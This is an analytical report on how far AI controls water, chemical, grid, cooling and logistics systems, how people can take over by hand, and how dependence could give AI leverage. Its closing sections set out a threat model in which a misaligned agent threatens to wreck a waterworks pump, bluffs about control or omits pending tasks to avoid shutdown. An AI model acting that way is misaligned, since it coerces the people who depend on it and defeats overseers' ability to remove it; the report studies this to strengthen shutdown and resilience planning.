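K-water, South Korea's public water company, may have given AI more control than any other water utility. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes learned models that control all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone. Every one to five minutes, the models use sensor readings to set valve openings, stirring speeds, filter schedules and doses of coagulant and chlorine. The models are fairly simple, such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. For coagulation, the software sorts the river water into one of ten types, such as muddy or full of algae, then predicts the dose. Operators who relied on laboratory tests needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

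Shin lists 43 plants with the system. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited the Hwaseong plant, also reports that AI controls the plant's inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use (AWWA, 2025). In its notes, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in dosing as minimal, but also lists 25 employees working at the plant in shifts. Both outside accounts probably relied on information from K-water. They are decent evidence that the AI works at level 3, but poor evidence of how well it performs. Shin does not specify the dosing limits.

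Another Korean utility, in Daejeon, put an AI system for coagulant dosing into full operation in May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

The clearest case in a chemical process is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where one unit uses a solvent to wash acidic gases out of natural gas, much as an ammonia plant washes out carbon dioxide. The Japanese company Yokogawa trained several controllers by trial and error in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases to run the unit directly. It connected them through the plant's existing control system, so its safety functions still apply. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), which carries the companies' statement, reports that the controllers cut solvent and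 steam use by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent, though the detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa calls the controllers agents, but they are narrow and work at level 3.

Ammonia producers have been more cautious. At the Qatar Fertilizer Company (QAFCO), machine-learning models recommend settings and operators decide whether to use them, which is level 2. Industry EMEA's *QAFCO increases ammonia output with AI-based framework* (2026), which comes from the supplier, Baker Hughes, credits the programme with raising daily ammonia output by 0.8 percent. Imubit, another vendor, offers ammonia producers a level 3 controller that writes new set points every minute within limits the plant's engineers choose.

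The Chinese company Envision describes its wind- and solar-powered ammonia plant at Chifeng as "fully AI-enabled". *Envision & KBR* (Atchison, 2026) reports that one large model analyses weather data while another helps match hydrogen and ammonia production to the uncertain power supply. That sounds like level 3, but New Energy World noted that Envision had given no details of the system.

Atchison also describes an AI platform that gives ammonia plant operators insights to act on, from the engineering company KBR and the AI developer Applied Computing. Applied Computing's president says KBR has licensing relationships with plants that hold half of the world's ammonia capacity. If many of these plants adopted the same model and later let it write set points, one faulty version could cut output at all of them at once, by more than other suppliers could replace.

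Cooling was one of the first fields in which AI controlled equipment directly. In 2018, Google let a learned controller run the cooling in some data centres, after about two years of only making recommendations. Staff can take back control at any time. The air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep* goes further in that an AI agent, rather than a narrow controller, chooses its settings. The agent works within fixed limits, so it is still at level 3.

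In logistics, reordering software has long placed orders without approval, and AI is now taking over some of the driving too. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the autonomous trucks of Aurora, a US company, had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in July the company began to put a second generation into service, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. The driving system is narrow: it steers and brakes without approval, but only on routes and in conditions that the company has cleared, and people or other software decide what the truck carries and where. A fleet of such trucks is therefore at level 3.

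### Language models in the grid control room

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service, usually for maintenance, and about 200 for transmission equipment. For each request, staff have to check that the grid can operate without that generator or equipment.

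Language-model agents now do a first review every night. One writes a report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system is in production and processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. The agents cannot approve a request or switch anything, so they work at level 1. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built the system, but independent reporting supports parts of his account. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that CAISO's staff tested the agents one at a time during the pilot because AI systems can hallucinate.

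Staff used to spend about 40 hours a day reviewing the requests, or three to four minutes on each. The agents take about a second per request. If reviewers start to look closely only at what the agents flag, a problem the agents miss could get through. Khuhro gives no figures for how often reviewers disagree with the agents, which would be the best evidence that reviewers still check the agents' work.

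EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, has built a similar level 1 tool that lets operators ask questions about grid alarms in ordinary language (EPRI, 2026).

The US Energy Department wants AI to do much more. Its Genesis Mission connects the supercomputers, data and instruments of 17 national laboratories, and the department says its grid work could speed up decisions by 20 to 100 times. One of the laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a planned national AI platform that would support grid operators in real time (PNNL, 2026). Researchers will train it on control data, past emergencies and stress tests before grid operators try it out.

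Most of what the laboratories have described so far belongs at level 1:

- Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a set of language-model agents that recommend actions and explain them. Its developers say it does not replace operators.
- The National Laboratory of the Rockies works on faster checks of whether the grid would stay stable if a storm knocked out several components at once, according to Medeiros Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*.
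- Brookhaven leads a $14.2 million project for a model that could simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* presents it as a tool for planning where to add new loads.

Longer-term aims include giving AI more control. In *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, updated in October 2026, the National Laboratory of the Rockies says human experts remain responsible for approving decisions, but it also lists "predictive online control", which would be at least level 3, among the things AI could bring to grid operations. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports that a separate partnership under the Genesis Mission, to which Microsoft has committed $60 million, is using AI to automate the control of nuclear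 reactors. These are research programmes, and none has yet put a language model in charge of a public grid.

### AI agents for water utilities

Vendors now also offer AI agents to water utilities. In October 2026, Xylem Vue promoted agents for maintaining service, documenting decisions for auditors and preserving the knowledge of retiring staff. The company says in Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* that a separate layer of software controls what the model can access in a utility's operational systems. The agent's level therefore depends on the permissions that layer grants. An agent that can only read data can only advise, but changing its permissions could raise it to level 3 in an afternoon without changing the model.

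Water specialists have not agreed on where such agents should be used. In Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, Karmous-Edwards, Bochman and four co-authors argue that the hype and the warnings about connecting generative AI to critical infrastructure both contain some truth, but neither extreme helps a utility decide what to do now. According to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, an industry group plans to publish a guidebook in January 2027 on where agents have worked and where utilities should avoid them.

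K-water could be the first to combine narrow models with language models, since it already lets narrow models run its plants. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) reports that K-water agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation. The collaboration focuses on floods and stormwater, so it may not lead to agents that control the chemicals added to drinking water.

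### How many operators let AI act alone

No survey seems to answer this directly. The closest is an S&P Global (2026) survey of utilities and oil and gas companies. About a quarter of the AI projects respondents had funded in the past year aimed for full autonomy, with the AI acting without human intervention. Another 25 percent aimed to let the AI act under predefined conditions, which resembles level 3.

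These figures probably overstate how much AI controls equipment. They describe what the projects were meant to become, and they include office work such as summarizing documents, the most common general use, at 78 percent of companies. Only 37 percent of the projects begun in the past year were running and delivering value, and companies had ended 34 percent. If the fully autonomous projects succeeded at the average rate, about 9 percent of all projects would now be autonomous and running, and only some of those would move valves or breakers.

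Manufacturers also expect more autonomy than they have. In a 2026 survey by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, 66 percent said they used or planned to use AI agents in their operations, and 40 percent expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. The figures appear in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which the industrial software company AVEVA sponsored. AVEVA's product chief, Rob McGreevy, expects AI agents to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, repetitive tasks. His forecast is more credible than most vendors' because AVEVA would gain from predicting more autonomy.

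### What pushes control upward

Money is the most obvious reason. K-water expects its system to save $6.79 million a year, against $34.6 million for the pilot and expansion, so it would pay for itself in about five years if running costs are small. Nearly half of the saving, $3.15 million, comes from needing fewer inspections because software detects failing pumps and motors early, which requires only level 1. The main saving from automatic dosing is $1.94 million in lower chemical costs.

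Nitrogen+Syngas' *AI and the nitrogen industry* (2025) estimates that AI typically cuts the energy ammonia plants use per tonne by 2 to 15 percent. Fuel is such a large part of the cost of ammonia that even a 2 percent cut would interest most owners. A plant can get part of this saving with an operator approving each change, but a person can hardly approve new settings every minute through the night.

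The American Water Works Association estimates that more than 30 percent of US water professionals will retire by 2030, according to Water Online, which adds to the pressure on utilities. Utilities can hire replacements, so there may not be a shortage, but the people who leave know things about their plants that nobody has written down. This loss affects small utilities most, and they also have the fewest people to supervise an AI. Relying on AI for a long time may also weaken the remaining staff's skills.

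Grid operators have a different reason, which is speed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) argues that small, scattered energy sources require faster decisions than traditional methods can deliver. This supports quick advice more than it supports removing approval. According to PNNL, operators reviewing market data can have as little as three hours for important decisions. That is a short time for a person to work through the data alone, but ample time to check an AI's proposal. Relays and governors already act within seconds by fixed rules. The case for level 3 is strongest for problems that develop over a few minutes, like the voltage rise in Spain.

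### What holds it back

Liability is unsettled in most of these fields. When an autonomous system does something unintended, 36 percent of the energy companies in S&P Global's survey mainly blame the internal team that built or deployed it, 26 percent blame the vendor, and 24 percent divide responsibility among technical and business teams. Engineers who expect to be blamed have good reason to keep a person involved in the system's decisions.

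Aurora has dealt with this by taking on the risk itself. It holds the operating permit, controls the trucks and carries the insurance, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). From 2027 it wants to move customers to a cheaper subscription under which they buy and manage the trucks. Carriers and insurers will then have to agree on who pays after a crash.

Certification is slow partly because the rate of rare accidents is hard to measure. Large trucks in the United States have a little under two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than 0.01 fatal crashes over Aurora's 440,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence of how often its trucks would have one. Companies therefore rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Aurora's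 rival Kodiak had completed 93 percent of its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks in September and still planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Politics can delay approval further. California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

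The power and water sectors have official guidance on AI but no equally clear path to approval for AI that acts alone. K-water is working on an international standard for AI water treatment plants and hopes to finish it by 2027. In the consultancy Grant Thornton's survey *Energy insights* (2026), 57 percent of energy leaders blamed governance or compliance barriers for disappointing AI results, and only 17 percent said they were ready for an independent audit of how they govern AI.

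Old equipment may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. An AI cannot adjust a valve that someone has to turn by hand, or learn from measurements that nobody recorded. Busan Metropolitan City plans to install AI at one waterworks while rebuilding it, and expects to finish in 2029. Nitrogen+Syngas warns that missing timestamps, drifting sensors and a lack of recorded failures make models of ammonia plants less reliable, and that models can fail when a plant changes its feedstock or equipment. It advises operators to start safety-sensitive systems in an advisory or "shadow" mode, in which the AI's choices do not affect the plant.

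### Which of the five systems an AI agent could run today

Here, an AI "runs" a system if it handles normal operation without a person approving each step. Fixed-rule controllers and interlocks stay in place, and people still do repairs. The answers are judgements, because few operators have published trials of AI agents on real equipment.

| System | Highest level in use | Main evidence | Could an AI agent run it? |
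|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and buildings | 3 | Google; *Narrow and Deep* | Yes |
| Water treatment | 3, narrow models | K-water; AWWA | Probably, at a modern plant in ordinary conditions |
| Logistics | 3, narrow models and ordering software | Aurora; supermarket chains | The planning, but not the physical work |
| Ammonia and similar plants | 3, in single units | Gas Processing News | No |
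| Electricity grid | 1 for language models | Khuhro; PNNL | No |

Cooling is the easiest system for an AI agent to run because temperatures change slowly and a simple cut-out can stop most bad settings. At a waterworks like Hwaseong, an agent could supervise the narrow models that already control dosing. Leaving the agent unsupervised would be much riskier during a flood or a chemical spill, when the water no longer resembles the data those models were trained on. An agent couldn't run an older waterworks with manual valves until someone rebuilt it.

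A capable agent could probably handle one supermarket chain's ordering and routing today, which would be level 4 because it would deal with suppliers, warehouses and lorries together. People would still have to pick most of the goods and drive most of the lorries. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, very few for a country that moves most of its freight by road.

An ammonia plant combines many units like the one at Fadhili, and controlling it during steady production is easier than starting it cold or recovering from an automatic shutdown. Those two tasks need people on site to inspect equipment and work valves, and there is no published case of an AI agent in charge of either.

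The grid is the furthest from AI control because fixed rules, conventional software and human operators still run it. An agent could already prepare much of the operators' daily planning. But if tired operators approved its switching plans without reading them, it could cause a blackout from level 2.

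## How far people can take over by hand

If an AI system fails or its operators have to switch it off, something else has to do its work. When only the AI stops, the local controllers can hold the last set points, and operators can change them from the control room, as they did before the AI took over. When the control room's computers stop too, someone has to walk round the plant and read the gauges. When the local controllers also fail, people have to work the pumps and valves themselves.

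### What manual operation takes

To run the town water tank by hand, an operator needs a switch beside the pump that works without the PLC, and a way to tell the water level without the failed sensor. A pressure gauge at the foot of the tower is enough, since the pressure there rises with the water level. Motorised valves need handwheels, and a large valve can take a hundred turns or more. The instructions should be on paper, because staff may lose access to any manual stored on the plant's network. Staff also need enough practice to follow the instructions in the middle of the night.

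People are often the scarcest item on this list. Keeping one person at a plant around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time workers once holidays and sickness are included. The waterworks in Braham, Minnesota, which the town ran by hand after the July attacks, has two full-time workers.

Operators can make the job easier by running the plant at a steady flow and dosing somewhat more than they think they need, but the higher dose uses up stock faster. The treatment works in the earlier example used 600 kg of coagulant a day at a dose of 30 milligrams per litre. If its staff raise the dose to 40 milligrams per litre, the nine-tonne store lasts about 11 days instead of 15. Manual operation can therefore keep output (m) high while shortening the buffer (B).

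### Which of the five systems people can run

| System | What people can do by hand | What limits them | Longest case described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small waterworks | Run pumps, set doses, wash filters | Staff numbers, sudden changes in the raw water | At least several days, Braham |
| Refrigeration | Switch compressors, move food elsewhere | Too many sites to watch | None |
| Logistics | Paper orders, fixed routes | Knowing what each shop needs | 17 days, UNFI |
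| Electricity grid | Switch substations, phone power stations | Balancing takes seconds | About two months, Ukraine |
| Ammonia plant | Work single valves, check a shutdown | Hundreds of linked flows and temperatures | None |

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sorts industrial processes by how fast they fail and how much it costs to stop them. If stopping is simple and cheap, the process should shut itself down. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

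An ammonia plant can stop safely by itself, and stocks usually cover the lost output for weeks. A power grid can fail within seconds, and a shutdown is itself the disaster that operators want to avoid. The grid can run for a while without its control room because governors and relays respond locally, but it can't run without those devices, so an AI agent should have no way to switch them off.

People can sometimes run a power grid by hand when its automation fails. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the equipment by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Two months later, the companies were still working without some of their automation. They could do this because the substations had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. Restarting a whole grid after a blackout is much harder, even with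 trained people at the power stations.

### Sixteen hours in Minot, North Dakota

On 14 March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot found ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment, on a server in the SCADA system that controls the plant. They unplugged the server and used manual procedures for about 16 hours, according to The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*. The city said the water stayed safe and the storage tanks kept the proper pressure. The plant serves about 80,000 people, far more than Braham's.

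In Minot, "manual procedures" meant reading gauges by hand more often than staff normally did. StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack* quotes a city spokeswoman comparing the lost system to a dashboard that brings all the gauge readings to one place. The local controllers presumably kept running the pumps. The case is good evidence that a mid-sized waterworks can manage without its central display for most of a day, but it provides little evidence about running one without controllers.

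The plant resumed automatic monitoring on an old server it still had. The city manager later said he wished he had called senior officials together sooner.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to manage for much longer. On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of its computers, and the company shut down its network to stop the spread. The attack affected all 35,000 employees, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Briggs was writing for Microsoft, which had helped with the recovery.

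Workers used pen and paper for the first days. They found customer orders in paper files, and some plants switched their machines to manual operation. Retired employees who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back.

Most of the company produced nearly as much as usual this way. The exception was Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for cars and buildings. The table shows its output, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019), Norsk Hydro's notices of 26 and 28 March 2019, and a later Argus Media report.

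| Date | Main units, share of normal output | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50 percent | Not given separately |
| 26 March | 70–80 percent | Not given separately |
| 28 March | 80–85 percent | 40–50 percent, up from 20 the day before |
| Later update | 85 percent | About 60 percent |

If output started at zero on 19 March and rose evenly between these dates, the main units averaged about 58 percent of normal over the first nine days. This is only a rough guide to m. The true average would be higher because some plants never stopped completely, but part of the later output relied on computers the company had already repaired. UNFI and Maersk did somewhat better, at about 75 and 80 percent, though over different periods. At UNFI, as at Hydro, the first days were by far the worst.

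Norsk Hydro estimated that the first full week after the cyber-attack cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner. It later put the cost for 2019 at 650 to 750 million. The company's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* gives a total of around 800 million kroner (roughly $90 million), of which the first week made up about two fifths. The company recorded 187 million kroner in insurance compensation in the fourth quarter of 2019.

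Hydro's factories were separate from its office computers, which helped it keep producing, according to the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil. Much of the machinery still worked, so workers mostly had to do by hand what the computers had done with orders and documents. A company whose AI ran both the machinery and the office work might have had to stop far more of its production.

### How operators lose the skill

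Hydro could call on people who had done the job before it was computerized. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that the operators then monitoring automation had learned to control plants by hand, but the next generation would never acquire those skills. With so many US water professionals due to retire by 2030, many utilities are probably close to losing the last of their staff who have them. In a two-person department like Braham's, one retirement can remove half of the staff's knowledge of the plant.

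Operators who stay get out of practice too. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skilled operators may also start to overshoot after years of only watching a screen. And when they take over, something has usually already gone wrong, which makes the job harder.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could, for example by opening a valve further as a pipe clogged. Asking staff to write down readings is of limited help because, as Bainbridge notes, people can record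 numbers without noticing what they are.

AI agents could make this worse. With conventional automation, operators still get practice from the faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Designers now want agents to handle those faults, which would leave operators with only the ones the agents can't handle.

### Does AI assistance erode skill?

In the best-known measurement, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result only as an early signal, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026)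 adds that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill should have lowered it.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after (odds ratio 0.93, 95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval. The comparison is loose because the two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one look less likely.

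Skills could fade more in a plant's control room than in either study. The doctors still did every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out, but an operator whose AI sets the chlorine dose may stop setting it at all. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did only about 180 examinations each with AI, while an operator might rely on it for years. There seems to be no published measurement of operators' skills before and after AI took over their work.

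A shorter experiment suggests that people's willingness to try may drop before their skill does. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems with AI help and then without it. In the second part, they solved fewer and skipped more than people who had never had help. This happened within one session, too soon for anyone to forget how to do fractions.

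### Isolating a plant for three months

On 28 July 2026, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the FBI and other partners published guidance on cutting vital operational technology off from all other networks while keeping the service going. The guidance is mainly meant to keep out hackers, but a utility that can isolate its systems this way can also run without an AI model in the cloud.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises operators to first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and how much power or water their most critical customers need. They should then separate those systems from the rest and plan to disconnect them in stages. In one example, a fictional electricity company starts by blocking remote workers and ends with complete isolation. The centre warns that isolation will trigger manual processes, and that operators in a crisis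 will compete for fuel, chemicals and repair contractors.

They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. An isolated plant's software goes without updates, and its staff have to carry data in on portable drives that may be infected.

In earlier guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) set a target of three months' isolation, about 135 times as long as Minot's manual operation. It expects some operators to struggle at first, depending partly on their staffing. The agencies say separation takes time and money but give no figure, and they report no trial of a full three months.

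Disconnecting a plant from outside networks would cut off an AI agent that runs in the cloud, but an agent on the plant's own computers would still be connected to the pumps. Staff therefore need a separate way to stop it.

### Stop commands, drills and stocks

Stopping an agent may not stop the actions it has already arranged. Suppose an agent at a waterworks has scheduled a pump to start at 2 a.m., ordered chlorine and asked another program to lower a set point overnight. If staff shut down only the model, all three may still go ahead. Gleb Tsipursky argues in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* that a stop command has to cover such tasks too.

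Cancelling the agent's tasks requires a complete list of them. Separate software should keep the list, since a misaligned agent could leave tasks out. In *Narrow and Deep*, all of the agent's commands pass through a single write path, which would be a natural place to keep it. Cancelling every task at once could do damage, for example by leaving a filter half washed with its valves open, so each task needs a safe way to end. The cost is probably modest for a utility with one agent and one write path, and much higher where an agent can use many outside services. No utility seems to have published a test of this kind of cancellation.

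Drills are better supported. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Operators can learn how a plant behaves from a crude simulator, but to practise fast reactions they need an accurate and expensive one. Research on high-risk industries has found that even brief refresher training slows the loss of complex skills. Hydro credited its existing emergency plans with helping it through the attack.

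By the formula for unmet need, a town with two days' stock that can keep up half its supply by hand has four days before anyone goes short. If practice and better equipment raise that share, m, to three quarters, it has eight days, the same as if it had doubled its stock. For Braham, two more days of water would take another 1,000 cubic metres of storage, which would probably cost a few million dollars as a tower. An hour's practice a week for both operators, at $50 an hour each, would cost about $5,000 a year, but only the stored water would help if the pump were wrecked.

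### Making a shutdown survivable

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers a more extreme case, in which AI systems are already outside anyone's control. Authorities might then have to shut down data centres, networks or, as a last resort, electricity. Cutting the power could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care, so the paper's framework combines emergency measures with preparations that it calls resilience.

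Part of this preparation is meant to keep a shutdown possible. All large power generation and distribution systems would have a physical off switch that people control and no software can override. Restarting them would require two authorised people on site. Robots would need regular permission from a human-controlled system to keep working, and their hardware would enforce this.

The other part is meant to help people get through a shutdown, with emergency food plans, secure supplies of medicines and backup power. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who expect people to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time, and that this might also deter an AI system from trying to take control.

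The framework is conceptual, with no costs or trials, and Gruetzemacher writes that a usable version needs much more work. Nuclear reactors already have rapid shutdown systems, so a protected off switch is a sound idea for a single plant. Putting one on every large part of a grid would be a far bigger job, and each switch would add another way to cause a blackout, by mistake or on purpose. People would also need to be able to restart the grid without the AI, which takes the same skills and practice as any other manual operation.

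Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment. That may be right, since hardly anyone opposes emergency food stocks. But Gruetzemacher also notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, so a lack of opposition has not been enough to make states act.

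## When dependence gives an AI leverage over people

Leaders may be less likely to order a shutdown if it would leave cities without water. An AI system that runs something essential might therefore stay in operation even after people have good reason to remove it. Leverage is the hold an AI has over people because removing it would deprive them of something they need. It differs from fragility, which is how much harm follows when a system, or the AI that runs it, fails or acts wrongly.

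An AI that runs a fragile system does not always have leverage over the people who depend on it. Suppose an AI agent sets the chlorine dose at a small waterworks, and staff can take over within minutes. A badly wrong dose could spoil all of the town's stored water, but the agent has almost no leverage because staff can switch it off without losing anything.

Another agent plans deliveries for a supermarket chain whose human planners have all left. Suppose a replacement takes 30 days to install, paper orders meanwhile keep three quarters of the goods moving, roughly as they did at UNFI, and shops hold three days' stock. By the formula for unmet need, removing the agent would leave customers short of 0.25 × 30 − 3 = 4.5 days' supply. The shortfall would be the same if the agent broke down, so an AI with leverage always makes the system somewhat fragile too.

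Making the second agent more reliable would reduce the risk of a breakdown but not the disruption from removing it. That disruption might even grow, because the people running a chain whose agent never fails have little reason to keep planners or practise working on paper.

### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. He argued that this power equals B's dependence on A:

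P(A over B) = D(B on A)

People depend more on a provider the more they want what it offers, and less the more easily they can get it elsewhere. If an AI agent runs a town's only waterworks, the town depends heavily on that agent. If staff learn to run the plant by hand, the town depends on the agent less, even though it needs as much water as before.

Dependence usually runs both ways, and the party that depends less has the advantage. Emerson wrote that the weaker party can restore the balance by wanting less, finding other sources, giving the stronger party something it comes to value, or joining with others in the same position. A town could ration water, keep a manual fallback, or agree with other towns that none of them will give in alone. Giving the AI something it values is harder to apply, because Emerson wrote about people and groups, and nobody knows what a future misaligned agent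 would value or whether people could withhold it.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that the structure of networks can also give states leverage. Global networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the payment messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions.

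A widely used AI model could become such a hub. Its provider, or a government with authority over the provider, could then cut off customers, which would give leverage to people rather than to an AI. A misaligned agent would have no legal authority, but if it worked inside the control systems of many companies, it might be able to watch those companies and cut them off directly.

The leverage that comes from controlling a necessity can also fade, as it did in the Russian gas dispute of 2022. Fear of the cost helped keep Germany from imposing an embargo on Russian gas, but once Germany had found substitutes, Russia lost a major customer and most of its leverage.

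### When a threat would work

An AI agent would need four things to turn dependence into a threat:

1. People have no quick replacement for what the agent does.
2. The agent knows this. One that can read tank levels and staff rotas could work it out, while one that sees only a few sensor readings might not.
3. The agent has a goal that the threat would serve, such as staying in operation.
4. People believe that the agent can and will carry out the threat, and that giving in would prevent the harm.

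The last condition depends on what people believe, whether or not it is true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls how customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they think it is about to fail. Similarly, an agent that falsely claimed to control a city's pumps might get what it wanted for a while. Staff can check the claim if they are able to walk to a pump and switch it by hand.

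A simple calculation shows how much a threat is worth. Let D be the harm if the agent carries out its threat, p the probability people give to that, and S the cost of removing the agent. If people refuse and leave the agent running, they can expect to lose pD. If they remove it in time, they lose S. The most they should concede is therefore

min(pD, S)

Everything in the table is measured in days of a town's water supply. D is the unmet need from a wrecked pump, which is 12 in the Braham example.

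| Case | D | p | S | Most worth conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can run the plant fully by hand | 12 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff can keep up most of the supply | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody can run the plant | 12 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Nobody can run the plant, but the threat looks like a bluff | 12 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the town is fragile, but the agent has no leverage. That result holds only if staff can remove the agent before it acts. If the agent could wreck the pump first, or had already arranged for damage after its removal, a manual fallback would help the town less.

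Giving in once also leaves the agent in place, so it can make more demands. If people lose two days' supply a year by meeting its demands, and would lose six days' supply once by removing it, removal loses less overall after three years. An official who expects to leave office in two years may still prefer to give in. Meanwhile, S may grow as staff forget how to run the plant, which makes removal harder for the next official.

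### Leverage without a threat

An agent that never makes a threat can still be hard to remove. Its operators may tolerate any misbehaviour whose harm is less than S. The insurer AIG did not have to threaten anyone to get an $85 billion rescue loan from the US government in September 2008, because the government expected the company's collapse to do much more damage.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) describes how competition could eventually make people depend on AI for basic needs. Companies that hand more decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, and people gradually lose the skills and the motive to do the work themselves.

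*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader version of the argument. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces this work, people lose much of their influence, even if no AI seeks power and each system does what its owner asked. In Emerson's terms, the economy comes to depend less on people as they depend more on AI.

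Organizations would have reason to replace human experts with AI, because an AI can be copied and runs day and night, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies and workers also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A water utility might stop training operators several years before an AI agent can do their job, and then have to adopt the agent because it has too few operators left.

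In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people cannot get necessities even though the economy is rich. AI companies might outbid them for energy and land, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar scenario, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The pumps and lorries would still run in that case, so manual operation and larger stocks would not help much. People would need income or a legal right to the necessities.

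Redistribution would help, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people live on payments the government funds by taxing AI companies, the government gains leverage over them. They compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

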